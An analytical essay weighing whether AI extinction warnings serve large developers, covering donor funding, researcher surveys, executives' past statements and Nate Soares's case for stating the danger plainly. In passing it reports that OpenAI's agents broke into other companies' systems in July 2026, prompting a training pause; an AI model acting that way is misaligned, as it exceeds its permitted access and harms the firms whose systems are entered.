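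For extinction talk to steer public debate in large developers' favor, reporters and officials would have to give insiders more weight than their knowledge justifies, and other people would have to lose influence as a result. Some evidence supports the first part. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, AI policy experts described companies' control over information about their own systems, and the status of technology executives, as sources of influence. But they were discussing influence in general, not extinction warnings. A count of whom newspapers quote on AI risk, before and after a prominent warning, would be better evidence. Reuters did report the objections of three of the four Stochastic Parrots authors within days of the pause letter, so critics from outside the companies got some coverage in 2023.

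*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) goes further, claiming in its summary that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. That is too broad, because someone at Anthropic can see how an unreleased model behaves in a test, which an outsider can't. But Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction is a forecast about companies, governments and technology that does not exist yet, and his job gives him only part of what he would need to make it. It would help if interviewers asked insiders whether they were offering an observation or a forecast.

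DAIR's authors agreed with the pause letter that decisions about AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", but they also objected to leaving them to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. They instead wanted a say for people already affected by AI systems, such as immigrants under automated border surveillance, workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies, and artists whose work the companies have used. These people know things about AI that Coxon does not, but their experience is little help in judging whether a future system could escape control.

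### Who pays for the warnings

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters in March 2023 that the pause letter asserted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk was the supporter people had in mind. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor on its list. Musk had cofounded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so a pause that stopped OpenAI first might have suited him. On the political right, David Sacks has widened the charge, dismissing calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

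The donation is real, and the conflict of interest is worth knowing about. But to show that donors produce the warnings, critics would have to show that the people who receive the money would say something else without it. Usually the belief seems to have come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that made the danger widely known, in 2014, seven years before this donation. Donors tend to look for people who already agree with them. They can then help those people reach a larger audience by paying for staff, open letters and conferences, and this weaker version of the charge is probably true of most causes.

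The critics also have funders and industry ties. The Ford and MacArthur foundations pay for much of DAIR's work, and Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Leading the Future, the fund that campaigns against state AI laws, started with more than twenty times Musk's donation. None of this shows that DAIR or Sacks is wrong. A donor network would be a separate problem if it hid the source of its money or made grants conditional on what people said, and grant agreements would be better evidence of this than a list of names.

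The donor charge also fits poorly with the claim that warnings serve the large developers. Musk donated to an organisation that wanted to stop OpenAI from training its next model, so any profit he hoped for would have come at OpenAI's expense.

### Alarm that uses up the will to act

Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks AI could kill everyone, reverses the distraction claim by complaining that company talk dissipates political will. In the Los Angeles Times, he contrasted such talk with "actually channeling that political will to do something good". Kokotajlo now leads an AI safety advocacy organisation and had advised Coxon before he resigned, so he had reason to be disappointed when the attention Coxon won went to the companies' own proposals.

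Suppose a senator's office gets a thousand calls demanding a law. Before Congress acts, the heads of the leading companies announce that they share the callers' fears and will let outside evaluators in, which is less than the callers wanted. The senator can now say that something is being done, the callers relax, and the bill is delayed, even though the companies never denied the danger.

Kayser-Bril noticed the same pattern in von der Leyen's 2023 speech, in which she went from extinction to praise for voluntary rules within seconds. He thinks the fear of extinction owes more to *The Terminator* than to facts, and he and Kokotajlo disagree about almost everything except how company warnings affect legislation. Someone could therefore believe this part of the charge and still think the danger is real.

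It is hard to know whether voluntary promises from AI companies weakened the political will for a binding law in September 2026. President Trump had called the danger a hoax, so a federal law was unlikely whatever the companies said. The Los Angeles Times reported that Democratic governors were rushing to show they took the warnings seriously, which suggests that some of the political will survived or even grew. An experiment could answer part of the question. One group would read a warning from an AI company, another would read the same warning followed by a promise of voluntary audits, and both would say how much they wanted a binding law. If the promise lowered support for the law, that would be good evidence for Kokotajlo's complaint.

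## Whether the warnings are sincere and what sincerity proves

Critics who accuse AI companies of seeking lock-in, sales or a distraction often suspect that the companies' leaders don't believe their own warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tried to refute both this suspicion and the accusations. He argued that AI experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried as those with ties, and that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. He added that the plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb", and wrote that this debate, unlike many others about AI, isn't hard to resolve.

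### How worried researchers outside the companies are

Alexander's main evidence for his first claim is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

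Survey respondents estimated how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 per cent. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the question's three versions, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

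The worry extends well beyond the companies, but that doesn't mean outsiders are "just as concerned". The general version of the survey question set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but lose power. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, is therefore claiming much more than the median respondent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are the views of a few outspoken people. The survey can't show what their colleagues think, because it probably under-represents the leading companies, which now publish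 less in the venues AI Impacts drew on.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a small group of 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would set off explosive growth.

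Most of Alexander's argument would hold without the phrase "just as concerned." If the fear of extinction were only a sales pitch, researchers with nothing to sell should put the risk close to zero, but half of those who replied put it higher.

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective.

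AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that its 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that it paid people to respond, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined to sound an alarm, and their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as everybody else's that year.

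That check misses people like Dietterich, who decline to take part because they object to the survey. A very small, informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that such views might explain about a tenth of refusals. Suppose a tenth of the people who did not reply in 2024 refused for that reason, and that all of them would have put the risk near zero. If the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more falls from 51 per cent to about 46. The result would be seriously undermined only if the majority who did not reply differ from the respondents in some way that nobody has measured.

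A rival survey from University College London found much less concern about extinction. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI, and received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if their work let them forecast catastrophes. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey used a weaker method, citing its response rate of 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey.

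The two results are compatible, since somebody can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fraud. But in the London survey 87 per cent also thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, which is surprising when half the profession expects a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Perhaps many researchers give a number when a survey asks for one and seldom think about it otherwise. For the next five years, 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred faster progress than at present, 34 per cent slower, and 29 per cent the current pace, although 72 per cent wanted more safety research.

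Alexander guessed that the numbers would be higher today. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent called it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent called it somewhat plausible. The poll is too small, and its question too different, to confirm his guess. In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This is easy to misread as support for extinction warnings, but the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or losses above $100 billion.

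### People who left, and people who stayed

Alexander also relies on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions in the same paragraph. Bengio is the better example of an independent expert. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he isn't worried, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

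Hinton is one of the people who gave up a job to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. People rarely give up that much to repeat something they think is false. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, has kept up his warnings for years. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted him on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

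Not everyone who leaves an AI company is alarmed, though. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody could prove the extinction claim wrong. "Scientific claims require falsifiability," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

The sacrifices are good evidence about the people who made them but little evidence about Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who stayed in the business and grew rich. Several of those who left accuse their former employers of recklessness. A critic could accept that Kokotajlo is sincere and still think that the chief executives are pretending.

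### What the company heads said earlier

Alexander answers that critic by going back to what Amodei said before Anthropic existed. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a debate on strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI extinction, and others. The record runs to 62 pages. Taking part shows that Amodei took the danger seriously when he had no AI product to sell, but it does not show how likely he thought the danger was.

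By July 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, where he and Christiano made up the safety team. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's plan of September 2026 is close to what Hedley proposed in 2017, when nobody was planning a stock market listing, so a listing is an unlikely explanation for the plan.

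The idea is older still. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines, and added the condition that they remain controllable. David Krueger, one of the researchers who conducted the 2025 interviews, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

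Altman's record is more mixed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down.

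An early statement is good evidence of sincerity only if the speaker had nothing to gain from it at the time. Amodei's 2013 debate meets that condition. Altman's 2015 warnings may not, because he was about to start an organisation that promised to build AI safely, and fear of unsafe AI was a reason to fund it. His later changes of tone also followed his company's needs fairly closely. But his public statements also fit a sincere account, in which he believed what he wrote in 2015, became more hopeful as chatbots turned out to be manageable, and grew worried again after his own company's agents broke into other firms' systems.

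### Technology executives who played the danger down

If talk of extinction helped large technology companies in general, their leaders should have joined in. By the end of 2024, most had instead dismissed the idea or avoided it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and his successor, Andy Jassy, praised AI to shareholders in 2024 without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI worked no differently from microwaves. Apple's Tim Cook called for regulation but avoided the question of extinction.

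Cade Metz recounts in his book *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg privately tried to persuade Elon Musk in 2014 to stop talking about the danger of AI, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. So the head of at least one large company thought extinction talk was bad for business long before most people had heard of it.

The warnings came mostly from Musk and from Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead companies founded to build general AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed the extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai told CBS in 2023 that people might at some point lose control of the technology.

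The same division remained in late 2026, though the executives who gave warnings now backed a slower pace or outside testing. Huang complained that there was too much alarm.

This comparison is strong evidence against a plot by "Big Tech", but only moderate evidence against a charge aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Nvidia and Meta had their own commercial reasons to dislike the warnings. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so they could profit from any attention the warnings brought without giving warnings themselves. A company whose only business is advanced AI has more to gain from the belief that advanced AI will change everything. But people who already thought AI would be immensely powerful were the most likely both to found such companies and to fear the technology, which would produce the same division between companies without a plot.

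### Whether a plot would make business sense

The public reaction in 2026 gives some support to Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb. Mowshowitz reported a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. A company that had spread fear to protect its sales would now have to sell to and lobby a public that mostly wants its work slowed or stopped.

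Mowshowitz makes a better argument from how the companies treat their staff. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about the danger. He says former employees tend to give such interviews because colleagues discourage current ones from talking and companies, especially Anthropic, sometimes withhold permission. A company that used extinction as advertising would want its researchers on camera. Hundreds of Anthropic employees did speak out, though, by signing the July letter.

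However, the same facts fit a company that wants to control the message. It might welcome an essay in which its chief executive warns of extinction and ends with the company's own proposals, but be much less happy for a junior researcher to say on camera that the company should stop. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that nobody planned it, because companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies. The argument from bad business works better against the claim that the whole industry is scheming than against the claim that a single company hopes to be known as the careful one.

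### What a sincere speaker can still get wrong

Alexander concludes that all the stories about corporate motives are false. But his evidence on early statements and independent experts bears only on whether the people giving the warnings believe them. Sincere warnings can still benefit large developers, just as the Baptists in Yandle's account sincerely supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales that benefited bootleggers.

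Some hostile critics have dropped the accusation of lying. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most people who warn about AI are "genuinely sincere" but objects that they want to become its permanent gatekeepers. That description fits a company that asks for strict tests it expects to pass, but it hardly fits Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome and wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. A real halt would leave Anthropic with no superintelligence development to control.

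Self-interest may also influence what people think should be done about a danger more than whether they see it. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017 and later cofounded Anthropic, which takes part in one. He could be honest about the fear and still have persuaded himself too easily that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. Someone who shares his fear could just as well conclude that Anthropic should close. The 2013 debate isn't evidence on this point, because he had no company to justify then.

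Employees face a smaller version of the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes Palisade's first 12 interviews, which Palisade admits are not a representative sample. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. He may be right about his work, but his salary depends on his believing it. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Irving, who no longer works for either company, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's cooperation and could stop on their own.

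A company can also use sincere employees, without asking anyone to lie, by choosing who gets to speak. Suppose one researcher fears extinction and wants outside testing, while a colleague fears it just as much and wants a halt. If the company sends only the first to brief senators, they will hear an honest warning but a one-sided account of the remedies. Records of which employees companies allowed to speak, and which they refused, would show whether this happens.

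Proving that a speaker has a motive to warn can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A roofer who says that your roof is about to leak wants the repair job, and the roof may be about to leak anyway. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If its maker would give a warning nine times in ten when a model is dangerous, and three times in ten when it isn't, then hearing the warning should raise the senator's estimate to 25 per cent. If the maker would give a warning nine times in ten in either case, because warnings bring in investors, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall to zero. The senator would then need someone other than the maker to assess the model.

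A critic can accept all the evidence of sincerity and still argue that the heads of some AI companies honestly fear extinction, have convinced themselves that their own company should be one of those building the technology, and promote the remedies that let it continue. Nothing in Amodei's early record contradicts this, and it would explain why the companies that warn most loudly also keep training new models. To prove it, the critic would have to show that these leaders rejected a safer course for unsound reasons, or that their companies kept employees who proposed less convenient remedies out of public view.

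The evidence rules out the claim that AI companies invented the fear of extinction for profit and that only people they pay take it seriously. The fear is older than the companies, Amodei discussed it when he had nothing to sell, and many researchers with no stake in the companies share it. The narrower accusation that an executive adjusts his warnings to suit his business has to be judged person by person, and it remains unresolved for Altman.

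## The argument for stating the extinction claim plainly

A company head who honestly fears extinction from AI has no easy way to prove it, because a dishonest one could use the same words. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that people who share this fear bring much of the suspicion on themselves by often keeping quiet about how great they believe the danger is and by proposing measures that would hardly help if they were right. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged them to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy.

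### From a mild bill to the suspicion of capture

Soares's main example is SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had friends among its drafters and says he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. His account of what went wrong has five steps, though he doesn't number them:

1. People judge a speaker's motives partly by whether the ask fits the danger.
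2. Someone who believes that AI will kill everybody, and who speaks openly, will ask for something strong enough to stop it.
3. SB 1047 came partly from people with that belief, but it barely alluded to extinction and more or less required companies to file annual safety reports.
4. Politicians therefore didn't see it as a response to a threat of extinction. They saw regulatory capture of an ordinary young industry.
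5. If the drafters had named the danger and proposed measures to match, politicians would have had no reason to read the bill that way.

Soares calls it "fishy" to ask for annual reports when you expect everyone to die, and he thinks people can often tell. If a neighbour says the dam above your village is about to burst and then collects signatures for a yearly inspection, you may wonder whether he believes it, or whether he or someone close to him would profit from the inspections.

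His description of SB 1047 is a little unfair, since duties such as reasonable care and outside audits were more than paperwork. But they were still a mild response for anyone who thought the next few models might end human life.

The evidence that politicians saw regulatory capture is thin. Soares quotes two politicians, and only one was talking about capture. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would set the United States "behind China in the race to lead AI innovation", which is a worry about speed. J.D. Vance did say it would entrench the existing technology companies. Neither quotation mentions SB 1047, which most large developers opposed. Vance's complaint in 2024 had been about alarming warnings from company heads, so he had heard the claim and distrusted it because of who was making it and what they wanted. This supports the idea that people compare a claim with what the people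 making it ask for, but it doesn't suggest that the warnings had been too quiet.

David Sacks's attack on Anthropic in October 2025 fits Soares's account better, because it followed a frightening essay by Jack Clark and the company's support for a mild law, SB 53. Asking for a stronger law might not have satisfied Sacks, though, since he objected even to the mild one.

Soares admits that the story of SB 1047 doesn't favor his view over the alternative. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Each of them could fit the same events to an opinion they already held.

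Soares gives two more examples of evidence that people interpret in opposite ways. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, rather dismissively, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. When an interviewer later asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took these as bad signs, but he took them as good ones because both politicians were at least discussing the real danger. If he would count both dismissal and agreement as encouraging, remarks like these can't test his theory.

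### Why MIRI chose blunt speech

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, had already made plain speech its policy. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce any lesser bill to an ineffective compromise. It thought lawmakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that building such systems would kill everyone, "including their children".

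Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic by staying within the *Overton window*, the range of views people can voice publicly without seeming extreme, and saving up its credibility. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations were already being diplomatic, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, so there was a gap for a candid group to fill. Second, audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when somebody was manipulating them. Third, only "the full unvarnished message" could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

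The argument about a gap supports having a few blunt organisations, but it would no longer apply if everybody became blunt. Soares went further a year later by addressing people in AI policy generally. But the private agreement that MIRI describes is a weakness for the diplomatic groups. If a senator's aide finds out that an organisation lobbying for audits would privately like a shutdown, she will wonder what else it hasn't told her. MIRI also accepts that, in the short term, officials may discount its views or stop inviting it if it speaks bluntly.

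Soares makes a similar case in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement. He argues against raising job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use in place of the fear one actually has. He writes that people are good at spotting dishonesty, and that arguments about an issue the speaker considers secondary tend to look "off". He also thinks the substitution is unnecessary, because officials are more willing to hear about extinction than advocates expect, and that it leads to the wrong remedies, since a rule that works against deepfakes does nothing to stop superintelligence. He adds that there may be too little time to spend years leading people from familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

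Only the point about dishonesty is directly relevant to the charge of hidden motives. The other three are about what works, and they would apply even if nobody suspected the speaker of anything.

Soares's favourite evidence that officials are ready to hear the extinction claim is a dinner in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest warning any of them gave was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

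In the discussion under Soares's essay, an organiser from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most advanced AI, said softer appeals had been disappointing. The organiser had expected people who joined for other reasons to start fearing extinction later, as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the group does.

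Both stories suggest that advocates can misjudge what an audience will accept. But they are anecdotes from people who favour plain speech, and the artists never heard the blunter message, so nobody knows whether it would have worked better.

### What an ask can tell a listener

Invented numbers make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose a legislator hears warnings about AI from many people and initially assumes that, out of 200 speakers, 100 are self-serving and 100 are sincere. The table shows how she expects each kind to behave, leaving out five self-serving speakers who do something else.

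| What the speaker does | Self-serving speakers who do this | Sincere speakers who do this | Chance that such a speaker is self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a mild ask, such as annual reports | 60 | 20 | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% |
| States the extinction claim plainly and asks for a halt that binds the speaker | 5 | 40 | 5 ÷ 45 = 11% |
| States the extinction claim plainly without such an ask | 30 | 40 | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% |

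On these numbers, Soares is right about mild requests, which raise the legislator's suspicion from 50 to 75 per cent. A plain claim with a call for a binding halt lowers it to 11 per cent. But if a company says AI could kill everyone and asks for nothing that would restrain it, her suspicion falls only to 43 per cent. The request for a halt accounts for most of the drop, because anybody can make a frightening claim, but few people who warn for profit would ask the government to stop their own business.

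Each row depends on the ratio between the two groups, and some of these ratios are easy to dispute. The 11 per cent figure assumes that only five in a hundred self-serving speakers would ask for a halt. But a halt could protect leading developers from competition if it let them keep selling their existing models. If 15 more of the self-serving speakers noticed this and asked for a halt instead of something mild, the figure would rise to 33 per cent.

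The 75 per cent figure depends on how seldom sincere people make mild asks. Many may make them because they think nothing stronger can pass, or because they think the danger is moderate. Suppose half the sincere speakers make a mild ask, a quarter ask for a binding halt, and a quarter speak plainly without asking for one. The legislator's suspicion after a mild ask is then 55 per cent, barely above where she started. A request for a binding halt still lowers it to 17 per cent, but plain words without that request now also leave it at 55.

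Stating the claim plainly could also backfire if extinction talk is good advertising. If 20 of the original 60 self-serving speakers drop their mild ask and say only that their product might end the world, a plain claim with no binding ask raises suspicion from 50 to 56 per cent. Critics who see extinction warnings as marketing have something like this in mind.

The legislator's starting point also matters. If she assumes that four speakers in five are self-serving, then under the original ratios she would put the chance that a particular speaker is self-serving at 92 per cent after a mild request, 75 per cent after plain words alone and 33 per cent after a request for a binding halt. She would still be more suspicious of a plain speaker who asks for no halt than an open-minded person would be of any speaker before hearing them.

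The example also puts every speaker into one of two groups, but an executive can fear extinction and still favour the remedy that suits his company. The example can't be used to judge how great the danger is.

A call for a halt is weaker evidence of sincerity when it comes from outside the industry, because the speaker gives up less. MIRI sells no AI models and would lose no revenue if governments banned them. A critic who thinks MIRI frightens people to attract donations would expect it to ask for a shutdown. A developer could show its sincerity by agreeing to stop, but MIRI's best defence against that critic is its long record.

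### Do the four statements bind the people who signed them?

The signers of the March 2023 pause letter were mostly asking others to stop, above all OpenAI. The Decoder reported early on that the 1,125 signatories included three researchers from DeepMind and one Google developer, but nobody from OpenAI. Those four were asking their own employers to stop. The many academics who signed would have given up little in a pause, as would the heads of smaller AI companies who signed, unless their companies were about to overtake GPT-4.

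The letter's request was also modest relative to its claim. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to use the six months to agree on safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months is a short time to do that for systems that, according to the letter, nobody could understand or reliably control.

The extinction statement of May 2023 has the opposite problem. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it committed them to nothing. Altman had objected that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the single sentence he then signed hardly had more nuance. A suspicious listener would say that he signed only the text that didn't restrain OpenAI. But he may have believed in the danger and thought a pause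 was the wrong measure. Signing the statement is consistent with both explanations, so it belongs in the example's 43 per cent row.

Even the statement's wording might not satisfy Soares, who considers "risk" a word for unlikely outcomes. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that if you believe a car is hurtling towards a cliff, you shout "STOP" rather than propose a talk about "gravity risks".

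The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 makes the demand that best fits a fear of extinction. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and no company could meet the Future of Life Institute's conditions for lifting it alone. But the publicised list of signatories did not include the people best placed to build superintelligence. Signatures like that of the Duchess of Sussex, named in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), show how widely people share the worry, but they give a legislator almost no evidence about the motives of OpenAI or Anthropic.

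A slowdown would restrict the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including Amodei. Their request does not restrict them yet, because someone else would later have to decide to use the tools for slowing down. It is still a partial commitment, because a company that has helped build those tools will find it harder to say later that slowing down is impossible.

Soares went through the letter clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. He didn't see how "security measures" could restrain machines that improve themselves, and he suspected that the letter used "emerging risks" so that the public would think of hacking while signatories thought of the end of humanity. He would have written that society may need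 "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He still called the letter progress and was grateful to its organisers.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but defended the softer text for the sake of the signatures. The names mattered because a demand commits the people it would restrict only if they sign it. A blunter text without Amodei's signature would have resembled the superintelligence statement, which made a strong demand but had few signers with anything to give up.

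Two years earlier, alongside its demand for a shutdown, MIRI had asked for much the same preparation as the signers of the July letter. It wanted governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development later. MIRI said plainly that it wanted to use the switch and why, while the signers left open whether to use it.

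In the four cases, no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed a demand that would have stopped his own company's work. Even if no company can realistically stop alone, a sincere executive could say that he would stop if his rivals did. Soares even counts it as plain speech for an executive to say, more bluntly, that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person.

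However, a speaker who expects his rivals to refuse risks little by making such a promise, so it reassures less than a halt that takes effect at once. Actions can be better evidence than promises. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but it did so after an embarrassing accident, so the pause is weaker evidence of what it would do in response to a prediction alone.

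### Objections to plain speech

Readers argued with Soares at length under his essay. One thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and so less likely to pass. He or she asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have.

Soares partly agreed. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory might be hindsight. He also noted that Newsom vetoed the actual bill, SB 1047, so arguably one with different contents would have had a better chance. He thought the mild bill did harm by teaching people that annual safety reports could more or less solve the problem. The commenter replied that the bill would have reduced the danger of an AI takeover, even if it fell far short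 of what was needed.

Newsom signed SB 53, which is some evidence for the friend who thought a weaker bill could become law. But Sacks still made his attack, so the milder bill did not end the charge of capture. The mild bill is a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wants a first law on the books, but it offers little to someone who thinks only a worldwide halt will save anybody, unless it leads to stronger laws later.

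Another reader thought a bill's effects matter and that whether it is "about" extinction is nearly irrelevant. Any sensible politician knows of laws that did things their supporters had not foreseen or had denied wanting. This is a good objection to step five of Soares's argument. If a rule would shut small developers out of the market, a preamble about extinction will not change that. Soares's advice avoids part of the problem, since he wanted the drafters to change the bill's substance as well as its language. Politicians would still have to read the provisions and work out who could afford to comply, just as they would with a timid bill.

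Soares's strongest evidence for plain speech was the praise his book received before publication, and he was open about how he had collected it. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few answers, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. People with a slight personal connection to the authors responded much better. Of about seven national security professionals the authors approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

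One reader found it hard to learn much from the endorsements, because the authors had probably sought strong quotations rather than representative ones. Somebody involved with the book replied that such praise would be surprising even if the authors had picked only the best of it, since most authors have nothing like it to pick from. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought no serious person would go near the subject, but it doesn't show how a typical senator would react. Soares was also asking his readers to pre-order the book, so he had a commercial reason to find the response encouraging.

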